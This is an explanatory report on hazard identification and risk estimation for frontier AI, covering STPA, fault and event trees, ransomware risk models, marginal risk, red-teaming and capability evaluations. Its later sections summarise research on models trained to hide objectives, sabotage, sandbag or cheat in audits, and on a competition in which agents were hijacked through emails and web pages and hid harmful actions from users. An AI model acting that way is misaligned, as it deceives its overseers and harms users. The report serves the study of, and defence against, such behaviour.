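Leveson and Thomas say that in every evaluation comparing STPA with older techniques, including HAZOP and fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine), STPA found all the causes the others did and many more. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of an accident that had already happened but that the analysts did not know about. They say it also took much less time and money. However, Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, and the evidence they cite is presentations at workshops about it. The comparisons were also with other structured techniques, so they do not directly show how STPA compares with a good discussion among experts.

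The most concrete evidence from the software industry is a pilot at Google. Mylius reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for flaws that could make a service unreliable. Google concluded that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The company kept using the method, and the USENIX article reports hundreds of scenarios from later analyses, each of which took some weeks of engineers' time. Google now promotes STPA on its website as a way to discover risks that nobody was looking for.

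If the estimate is right, this is a good result for a small amount of work. But it is an estimate of what would have happened, and it is easier to see how to prevent an incident once it has occurred. The published accounts include no comparison with what two equally good engineers would have found in five months of reading code and talking to colleagues. The count of scenarios is also hard to interpret without knowing how many would ever have caused an outage.

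Skill also seems to matter a great deal. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes how hard it was to spread the method within the company. A typical control structure there has 10 to 15 boxes, and learning to choose the right ones takes time and expert help. Only about half of the people who registered for the first three-day workshop came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to analyse their own systems.

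For frontier AI the evidence is weaker still. Google's engineers were studying software written for a known purpose, and they wanted to prevent outages. Their results do not show how many ways STPA would find to misuse a general-purpose model. The results more plausibly apply to the organisation around the model, because an AI company's approvals, monitors and reports resemble the systems Google analysed. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find such problems, and accepts that the method is qualitative, so it gives no probabilities.

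Mylius also proposes a test that would help settle the matter. An AI company would assign one or two people to carry out an STPA on a single threat, then compare the results with the hazards its current process had found. It would record the cost and judge how serious the new scenarios were. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The test would be better if a second team spent the same amount of time on the threat using only discussion, because any second look at a system will probably turn up something new.

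### What developers say they do

In 2025, Mylius examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found references to workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Experts in a workshop can be very good at finding hazards, but an outsider cannot tell which questions they asked, and the company itself may not know which parts of the analysis to redo after it changes the model.

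The finding still seems to hold in 2026, although the evidence is indirect. In April, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that established risk management and hazard analysis techniques were still used comparatively little for frontier AI. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reported no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, or even on what good practice should involve. It also notes that the European Commission's code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, so a developer that relies on workshops can argue that it complies. Some companies may use better methods than they publish. Mylius recommends that they describe their method in their safety frameworks, which would take little effort and let others judge it.

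### How complete is the list?

Structured analysis produces long documents, and people may mistake length for coverage. Koessler and Schuett warn that taxonomies in particular can seem more complete than they are when there is little data to check them against. Jackson and colleagues observe that many entries in the MIT repository overlap, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many different risks it covers. Touzet and colleagues find that published detailed scenarios tend to concentrate on a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

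A method biologists use to count animals can also estimate how many hazards a search has missed. Suppose two teams search separately, one finds 30 hazards and the other 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all hazards, then its 20 hazards are 40% of the total, so the total is about 50. Together the teams found 38, so they missed about 12.

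The estimate depends on the teams being independent and on all hazards being about equally easy to find. Suppose instead that both teams start from the same taxonomy and their lists share 18 hazards. The same calculation gives a total of about 33, of which they have found 32. The search looks almost finished, although the teams have found fewer hazards than before. A shared starting list makes people agree, and it is easy to mistake their agreement for evidence that nothing is missing. It may therefore be better for a team to write its own list before consulting a taxonomy.

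Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using language models to suggest hazards, with people choosing which suggestions to keep. Mylius argues that structured methods make this more practical because they divide the work into small tasks that a person can check. A control structure with 30 control actions leads to 120 questions about how those actions could be unsafe, before anyone starts on the loss scenarios. A model can draft answers to all of them, and each answer refers to a particular arrow in the diagram.

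It is less clear how far to trust those answers. Mylius cites a 2025 study by Graydon and Lehman, who looked at proposals to have language models write safety arguments and concluded that people should treat the proposals as experimental until research showed that they worked. Mylius expected newer models to become much more reliable at such work. But even a very capable model has probably been trained on the same published taxonomies that the experts have read, so if it repeats their list, this is weak evidence that the list is complete. New suggestions are more informative, so a developer could have its experts finish their own list first, then ask the model for additions and count how many the experts accept as real hazards.

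## How is a known hazard turned into an estimate of risk?

A developer needs a risk model to learn which hazards matter most and where a safeguard would help, because a list of hazards shows neither. Touzet and colleagues divide risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which gives those steps a likelihood and a severity. The scenarios need to be specific because nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of something as vague as "a cyberattack using AI". The estimates then give the developer a reason to guard against one scenario before another.

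### Drawing the path from hazard to harm

The table applies four standard techniques to the hospital example, in the version where criminals use the model to break in.

| Technique | Question it answers | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Who might attack, what would they attack, and how? | A gang uses the model to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom |
| Fault tree | Which combinations of causes could produce this event? | The gang gets in if a fake email fools an employee or if the hospital has left a software flaw unrepaired |
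| Event tree | What could happen after this event? | Once the gang is inside, staff may or may not notice, and the backups may or may not work |
| Bow-tie diagram | Which safeguards come before this event, and which come after it? | Staff training comes before the break-in, and backups and paper records come after it |

Threat modelling deals with people who intend harm, so it would miss the agent that breaks in while fetching a file. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, build scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, this gives 560 possible combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour attacks that have often happened before. They acknowledge that this biases the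 selection towards familiar scenarios.

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event, as a fishbone diagram does, but it also records which causes are enough alone and which must occur together. Suppose a fake email gets the gang into the network 20% of the time, and an unrepaired flaw does so 12.5% of the time. If these two routes are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, so the gang gets in 30% of the time. To lock the records for good, the gang must get in and the backups must fail. Engineers look for the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event, called minimal cut sets. In this example, they are the email plus failed backups, and the flaw plus failed backups. Reliable backups would prevent both combinations, while staff training would prevent only the one that starts with the email.

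An event tree runs forwards from an initial event and branches wherever something can succeed or fail. Nuclear and aviation engineers combine event trees with fault trees, often using a fault tree to calculate the probability of one branch of an event tree. A bow-tie diagram joins the two around a single critical event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for humans losing control of a powerful agent. Its barriers include red-teaming and limits on computing power on the left, and internationally coordinated shutdown procedures on the right. The diagram makes it easy to see when nearly all the barriers are on the left, leaving little to limit the damage once the event has happened.

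### An event tree with numbers

Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to lock the records of large hospital groups, each success does $500 million of harm, and the model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%. The expected yearly harm is 20 × 0.01 × $500 million = $100 million without the model and 20 × 0.03 × $500 million = $300 million with it. These numbers and those in the next two tables are invented.

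The event tree splits the chance of success into three steps. Each percentage applies only to attempts that got through the step before.

| Step | Without the model | With the model | Attempts remaining, with the model | Safeguard it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals make a serious attempt | – | – | 20 | The developer bans users who plan attacks |
| They get into the network | 20% | 30% | 6 | The hospital repairs software flaws |
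| They reach the records unnoticed | 25% | 50% | 3 | The hospital divides its network and monitors each part |
| The backups fail | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | The hospital keeps backups offline |

The model helps criminals most once they are inside the network, where it doubles their chance of reaching the records, so a developer might concentrate on training it to refuse that kind of help. A good safeguard against an AI hazard may also have nothing to do with AI. If the hospitals cut the chance of backup failure from 20% to 5%, expected harm with the model would fall to $75 million, less than before the model existed.

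The calculation multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Which input matters most depends on how uncertain each one is. The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values with the model.

| Input | Plausible range | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 15 to 30 | $225 million to $450 million |
| Chance of success | 1% to 10% | $100 million to $1 billion |
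| Harm per success | $250 million to $1 billion | $150 million to $600 million |

With these ranges, the chance of success matters most, so the developer would learn more from studying it than from counting criminals. The expected harm ranges from $37.5 million if all three inputs are at their lowest to $3 billion, or 80 times as much, if all are at their highest.

The inputs may also affect one another. If the model makes attacks easier, more criminals may try. An increase from 20 attempts to 40 would raise the expected harm to $600 million. Murray and colleagues accept that their method does not measure this link.

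A subtler mistake is to multiply averages. Suppose criminals can enter 10% of careful hospitals and 50% of careless ones and, once inside, can reach the records unnoticed in 20% of the careful and 80% of the careless. If there are equally many of each, the averages are 30% and 50%, which multiply to 15%. The true figure is 21%, because most of the hospitals they enter are careless. The second step should therefore use 70%, the chance of reaching the records unnoticed in a hospital the criminals have already entered.

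### Asking experts

Records of past attacks can supply some of these numbers for a world without AI. There is much less evidence about how a given model changes them, so risk modellers ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts estimate separately, learn what the others think and why, and then estimate again. Because they commit to a number before hearing from the others, a confident speaker has less influence over the group.

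SaferAI's team uses a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. To connect test results to risk, Murray and colleagues ask them to imagine that a certain test task is the hardest one an AI model can solve, and to estimate the probability that a criminal group with full access to that model would succeed at a step of the attack.

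A computer then combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It first turns each expert's ranges into probability distributions. Then, many thousands of times, it picks an expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total. The results show modellers the range of totals and how often the total fell in each part of that range.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason, so the experts assessed only one. For the rest, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five kinds of security specialist.

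There is some evidence that expert review catches errors. The team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, which are easier to judge. In the Delphi study, one expert's estimate of a quantity with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same estimate regardless of how capable the imagined AI was. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, which suggests that some were overconfident.

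### A risk model of ransomware

The scenario that the human experts assessed concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are gangs of about ten people, and the victims are small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly harm without AI:

10 gangs × 200 attacks per gang × 6.4% success × about $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million

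The 6.4% is the product of the chances of several steps, including a 60% chance that the gang gets into the company's systems, a 65% chance that it spreads through them, and an 80% chance that it locks the files at the end. The harm per success consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is around $550,000. These figures are uncertain, since two security companies' estimates of the average ransom across firms of all sizes differed about fourfold.

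As a check, the team calculated the income the model implied for each gang member. It was about $210,000 a year before costs, which seemed plausible.

The simulated experts then estimated the harm with AI. In the table, 5% of simulation results were below the low figure and 5% were above the high one.

| AI available to the gangs | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
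| AI that can solve all the test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the AI of 2025, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The most likely figure is almost the same as the estimate without AI, but this doesn't show that AI makes no difference, because the two come from different calculations and the average of a distribution that stretches so far upwards is well above its most likely value. The first row predates Claude Mythos Preview, so the second row is probably closer to what today's models could do.

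The human experts expected AI to cause a much larger increase in harm than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. These quantities aren't capped at 100% as probabilities are, and moderate differences in several estimates become a large difference when the estimates are multiplied together.

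The humans also disagreed with each other. Some thought AI would do little to increase the number of gangs, because the main obstacle is gaining entry to a criminal network. One such network, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware that anyone can download. Identifying this disagreement is useful because investigators can help resolve it by looking at who is starting new gangs.

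The best AI of 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two: ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop comes from how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities, the team calculates an average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the lowest loss is zero, the most likely is $1 million and the highest is $20 million, the average is $4 million. Reducing the highest to $8 million halves the average, even though the most likely loss stays the same. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, so the drop is weak evidence that AI hinders spies.

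Some of the team's assumptions raise the estimates, such as that attackers can get around an AI model's refusals and that defenders do not improve their own methods. Leaving most rare, extreme losses and entirely new kinds of attack out of the risk model lowers them. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, but thinks the estimates can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first.

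### Added risk and total risk

In the hospital event tree, the total risk with the model is $300 million a year, and the model's marginal risk, the amount it adds, is $200 million. Companies increasingly assess marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider this generally sensible, partly because catastrophes are so rare that comparing the risk in two situations is easier than estimating the total risk in either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists heightened marginal risk as one feature of the risks best suited to company safety frameworks in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

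The idea is especially important for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap and accessible tools can already do. It also notes that most evaluations do not make this comparison systematically, and that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm the model might cause later.

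The estimate of how much risk a new model adds depends on the baseline, which could be a world without modern AI, the models of 2023, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews company policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline to use. It warns that if developers compare each model with the most dangerous ones already available, every model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

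In the hospital example, suppose the chance of a successful attack rises from 1% to 3% over ten releases. Each release adds 0.2 percentage points, and so $20 million in expected yearly harm. A company that accepts up to $25 million of added harm relative to the previous release will approve all ten, and the total will triple. If it instead measured added harm from before the first release, it would stop at the second, because the two together would add $40 million.

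A company may see little point in paying for stronger safeguards on its own if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already available, since criminals can use that one instead. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, but point out that the company may misjudge its competitor's model and safeguards. The reasoning also fails for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad health advice. They also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

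A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, makes a simpler objection. There are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so each one's share of the risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is far too high, each share probably is too. Marginal risk can understate the total by even more than this. With ten interchangeable models, removing any one would barely reduce the risk, so each has a marginal risk close to zero even if together they add $200 million a year.

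Marginal risk, measured against today's alternatives, is the right figure for judging whether withholding one model would help. Judging whether the whole industry has become too dangerous instead requires an estimate of total risk, or of risk relative to a fixed baseline. Developers could publish both kinds of estimate.

### How far to trust the numbers

Most companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, without estimating the harm that would result. Murray and colleagues object that without such an estimate, nobody can calculate how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether it is enough. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses stay flat, the model is probably wrong, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to test. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable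 Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of AI catastrophe, invites companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to quantify their beliefs so that others can criticise them, and expects those beliefs to stand up poorly to criticism.

Expressing risk as a number also makes it possible to compare AI with other dangerous technologies, such as aviation, where the US regulator sets a numerical limit on catastrophic failures. But Touzet and colleagues, who studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can rarely give such guarantees, because they don't understand well enough how their models work internally. They therefore have to rely more on probabilities than the aviation industry does, with much less evidence to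 support them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, but that an irreversible or global AI disaster might leave no chance to do so. A short record without disasters is also weak evidence of low risk, since even a serious hazard can go years without causing harm. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

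This problem is more serious for some hazards than for others. Ransomware gangs have attacked many companies, and the victims' losses give modellers a starting point they can check and correct. Loss of control has no comparable starting point, so an expert's probability mostly reflects that expert's opinion. It may still be worth writing down, but an average of nine such probabilities is still a summary of opinions rather than data.

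Even for ransomware, the estimates are too wide for some decisions. A regulator willing to tolerate $500 million of harm a year could not tell from a range of $9 million to $1.75 billion whether the risk was acceptable. Comparisons between safeguards can be much more certain. In the hospital example, cutting the chance of backup failure from 20% to 5% reduces the expected harm by 75% whether criminals make 15 attempts a year or 30, provided they do not switch to another kind of attack.

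Assessors can also use numbers less precisely. Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihood and severity in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, which makes it harder to mistake a rough guess for a measurement. Where severity is difficult to price, Campos and colleagues suggest describing the harm in words and setting a limit only on its probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts would still have to estimate that probability, but they would not have to agree on the cost of a damaged power grid.

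## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

A risk model covers only the hazards someone has put into it. Before training an AI model, people find hazards by thinking about its design. Once they have a model to try, they can also red-team it, which means attacking it to see what happens.

### Targeted and open-ended exercises

Targeted red-teaming starts from a hazard that someone has already named. For example, testers might try to get a model to help them break into a hospital's network, although its developer trained it to refuse. If they succeed, the developer, which already knew about the hazard, learns that the safeguard is weak and roughly how much skill it takes to get past it.

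Open-ended red-teaming starts without a named hazard. Campos and colleagues say its main purpose is to find risk factors that the developer missed when modelling risks in advance. ISO's definition of risk identification includes finding and recognising risks, which only open-ended red-teaming sets out to do. Targeted red-teaming is closer to risk analysis, since it adds detail about a risk already identified. A targeted tester may still find a new risk by chance, but has little reason to follow it up.

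The two kinds of red-teaming overlap in practice, because even open-ended testers need some instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that instructions change which harms come to light, including when an AI model does the attacking. The researchers had one model attack five others, and varied the area of risk and the level of detail in its instructions. A single AI judge scored the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the example in an instruction like "look for anything dangerous, such as help with weapons" probably makes an exercise less open-ended.

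Companies don't always commit to open-ended red-teaming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 10% on this because the company praised its expert internal testers but didn't commit to any process for finding new kinds of risk.

### From an attempt to a risk estimate

Suppose the developer in the hospital example wants an open-ended test before release. It might go through six steps:

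1. The developer sets the scope: which version of the model to test, with which tools, and for how long.
2. It decides on access. Testers may only be able to send messages, or they may also see the training data and the model's internal workings.
3. It recruits testers. Technical skill is not enough, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of language, culture, law or ethics. For this model, someone who has worked in a hospital would be useful.
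4. The testers make their attempts, adapting to what the model does and keeping a record.
5. The developer sorts the findings. Campos and colleagues suggest several rounds of review, with more thorough analysis of the findings that prove significant.
6. It adds the confirmed findings to the risk model and estimates the risk again.

In the earlier fault tree, criminals got into the network 30% of the time, through either a fake email or an unrepaired software flaw. Suppose a tester connects the model to a telephone and finds that it can imitate an employee well enough to get the help desk to reset a password. If this works 10% of the time, independently of the other routes, the chance of getting in rises to 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37%. With the other figures unchanged, expected harm rises from $300 million to $370 million a year. Repairing software would not block the new route, but the hospital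 could require its help desk to call employees back before resetting a password.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that many exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what motivated people could do using ordinary tools such as web search. Criminals can also telephone a help desk themselves. If a human caller would succeed 8% of the time, expected harm through all three routes would already be $356 million without the model's imitation, which would add only $14 million. The finding would still be valuable because the old risk model had left out the telephone route.

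### Searching for a planted objective

After an ordinary red-teaming exercise, a developer can count the hazards that testers found but not the ones they missed. In an auditing game, one team plants a secret in a model and other people search for it without knowing what it is, so the organisers can check whether they found it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the best-known game of this kind, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the language model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

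Several teams identified both the objective and the particular biases the model was exploiting. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This is good evidence that people can discover a hazard nobody has described to them. It is weaker evidence that access to the data matters, because only one team lacked it and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also involved only one model with one hidden objective.

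Researchers can't easily get better evidence by repeating the auditing game with people. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that there are too few experts for reliable statistics. AI agents can start each attempt without knowing the answer, so researchers can repeat the game with them as often as they like.

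### Automated auditors

Anthropic had agents play the game that Marks and colleagues designed. It also gave a second kind of agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, ten other planted behaviours to find. Researchers have since built harder and more varied games:

- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess.
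- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. They did not train the saboteurs to avoid detection.
- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used five models, two of which secretly performed below their ability on some tests. The others had odd but harmless habits, meant to mislead the auditors.

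| Game | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, game from Marks and colleagues | One AI agent | Found the objective in 13% of runs |
| Anthropic, game from Marks and colleagues | Many agents with pooled findings | Found the objective in 42% of runs |
| Anthropic, ten behaviours | One agent holding many conversations | Found 7 of 10 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An agent that could only chat with the model | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
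| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same agent with the best extra tool | Found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | An agent alone | Exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A human working with the agent | Classified all 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | A human team, 160 hours of work | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same team, 80 more hours, allowed to train the models | Classified 2 of 5 models correctly |

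The rates are not comparable across games because the definitions of success differ. In the game by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent could make ten guesses and won if any was right. A developer with ten theories about a real model would still have to work out which one to believe. Anthropic used the game from Marks and colleagues while developing its agents, so the 13% and 42% rates may overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model.

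In *AuditBench*, the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Its overall rate of 58% implies only about 31% on the other models, which had learned from example conversations. Nobody planted the hazards of a real model, so it is hard to say which figure is the better guide to how often the agent would find them.

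Red-teaming can also produce false alarms. The human team in the sandbagging game wrongly accused all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were hiding their ability, a worse result than random guessing would give on average. When the team was later allowed to train the models, a single example of a correct test answer brought out the hidden ability and exposed the model they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so better performance did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

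In the sabotage game, the agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit and almost always flagged the sabotage in its reports on individual transcripts. It failed because, when it combined these reports into one summary, the clear cases got lost among many examples of milder misbehaviour. The human auditor read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and found the evidence within two hours. A developer that reads only the final summary may therefore miss a hazard that its own audit recorded.

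Where the search starts also affects what it finds. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that expands short starting instructions into long conversations. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. With the summaries, the agent's overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%, but its results on particular behaviours changed much more. It detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Running two different searches may be better than repeating the stronger one.

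A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to tell automated audits from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the tested models cheated did not change significantly, so the artificial setting does not seem to have hidden much cheating in this case. It could hide more if a model had a reason to conceal its behavior.

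Most of these experiments used AI models from 2025 as auditors. Today's models are probably better at searching but may also be better at concealment, and the published rates do not show which improvement is larger.

### A public competition

Public competitions bring in many more people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Participants tried to hijack AI agents through material the agents read while working, such as emails or web pages. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid it from its user.

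| | |
|---|---|
| Participants | 464 |
| Models | 13 |
| Scenarios | 41 |
| Attempts | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 (about 3%) |
| Lowest success rate | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Every model in a large red-teaming competition for AI agents failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's centre for AI standards, adds that the models differed sharply and that more capable ones were not uniformly safer. Successful attacks kept increasing roughly in line with attempts, so participants had not run out of ways to succeed when the competition ended.

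These rates do not forecast how often real attacks would succeed. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. But participants had only one turn to influence the agent. The models are also about a year old now. Averages can also hide a lot of variation. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition and failed at least once in each of the other 13.

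This exercise was large but targeted. The organisers had named the hazard and specified the harmful actions, so participants were not looking for new kinds of harm. They did show something new about a known kind, which is that many models share the same weaknesses. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

### Who tests, for how long, and with what access

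Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024, before most of this evidence appeared, that red-teaming was so flexible that it could become "security theater", as *Security practices in AI development* (2025) recounts. A company can choose which threats to test and then point to the exercise whenever someone raises a concern. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* likewise describes a field with no consensus on how to scope, structure or judge an exercise.

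The competition shows how much red-teaming results can depend on a few people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of similar attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of those groups each came from a single participant. If those four people had not taken part, the organisers might have concluded that the models had fewer weaknesses in common. When a company hires only ten testers, its results depend even more on who those testers happen to be.

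According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model can also change the results. Researchers have questioned whether red-teaming is reproducible at all. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks unchanged on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT families. A developer that tries a reported attack once without success therefore shouldn't assume that the problem has gone.

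Success rates can mislead even when everyone reports them honestly. Suppose two teams test the same model and each succeeds for the first time on its tenth attempt. The first team stops and reports a success rate of 10%. The second repeats the successful attack 90 more times, succeeds in 45 of those attempts, and reports 46%, although each team has found only one weakness. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates count as measurements of safety at all. For identifying hazards, the number of different weaknesses found is usually more informative than the number of successful attempts.

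A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the most serious problem is how to interpret an exercise that finds nothing, since the testers may only have tried the wrong attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding nothing does not imply low risk, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result can support and finds that no fixed test of feasible size is enough for sufficiently rare harms.

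A tester who works with one model at a time also cannot find some hazards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities but particularly difficult when several agents interact. Harms that build up slowly across millions of users are probably also hard to find this way, because no single conversation has to look alarming.

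### Making the results more trustworthy

One common remedy is to bring in outside teams, which may think of things employees would not and have less reason to keep quiet about them. But these teams may have little independence. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. Proposed solutions include pooled funding, a list of assessors that a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. "Safe harbour" agreements would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. These measures would not create more experts, and only a handful of well-funded organisations can currently do rigorous outside testing.

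Outside teams also need enough access. Ziosi and colleagues report that tests relying only on a model's outputs tend to miss risks, while developers worry that deeper access could lead to theft or misuse. Graded access is a compromise in which a developer gives testers more access as the risk increases, from ordinary messages up to inspection of the model's parameters inside a secure facility. The auditing games give this idea some support, since training data helped the teams in one game and permission to train the models helped in another. But more access doesn't guarantee success. In the sandbagging game, the team still misclassified three models out of five, and in *AuditBench* most tools for looking inside a model helped less than better ways of questioning it.

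Standard protocols would make exercises easier to compare, although Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus on what the protocols should contain. Such protocols suit targeted red-teaming because the question is the same each time. In an open-ended search, a fixed procedure could lead every team to overlook the same things. It may be better to standardise the reporting instead, so that every team records who took part, what they were told, how long they had, what access they got and how many attempts they made.

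Developers could also estimate how much their red teams miss by planting hazardous behaviours in copies of a model. Suppose a team finds seven of ten planted behaviours, along with 14 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there are about 20 unplanted behaviours in total, and the team has missed about six. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the team found unplanted behaviours at the 85% detection rate from the easier models in *AuditBench*, it would have missed two or three, but at the 31% rate from the harder models, it would have missed about 31.

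## What do capability evaluations say about risk?

Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs the dangerous tasks already in a developer's risk model. Developers need them in addition to red-teaming, which can reveal abilities that nobody expected. They usually report the results in a system card, a public document about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Many companies base decisions about safeguards on the scores, although inferring risk from a score requires several more assumptions.

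### How developers build an evaluation

In the hospital event tree, the model raised criminals' chance of reaching the patient records unnoticed from 25% to 50%. An evaluation could help to estimate the second figure, in four steps:

1. The developer chooses a step in the risk model, in this case the move from the edge of the hospital's network to the records.
2. It finds a task that stands for that step. Since it can't attack a real hospital, it builds a practice network with similar software and hides a file there.
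3. It tries to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Testers vary the instructions, supply useful tools, allow many attempts and use a version of the model that does not refuse.
4. It compares the score with a capability threshold, such as finding the file in half of all attempts.

Elicitation matters because criminals will also look for the best way to use the model. A model that finds the file in 5% of attempts looks weak if testers let it try once. Given 20 independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The 64% figure is more relevant if criminals can retry without alerting anyone.

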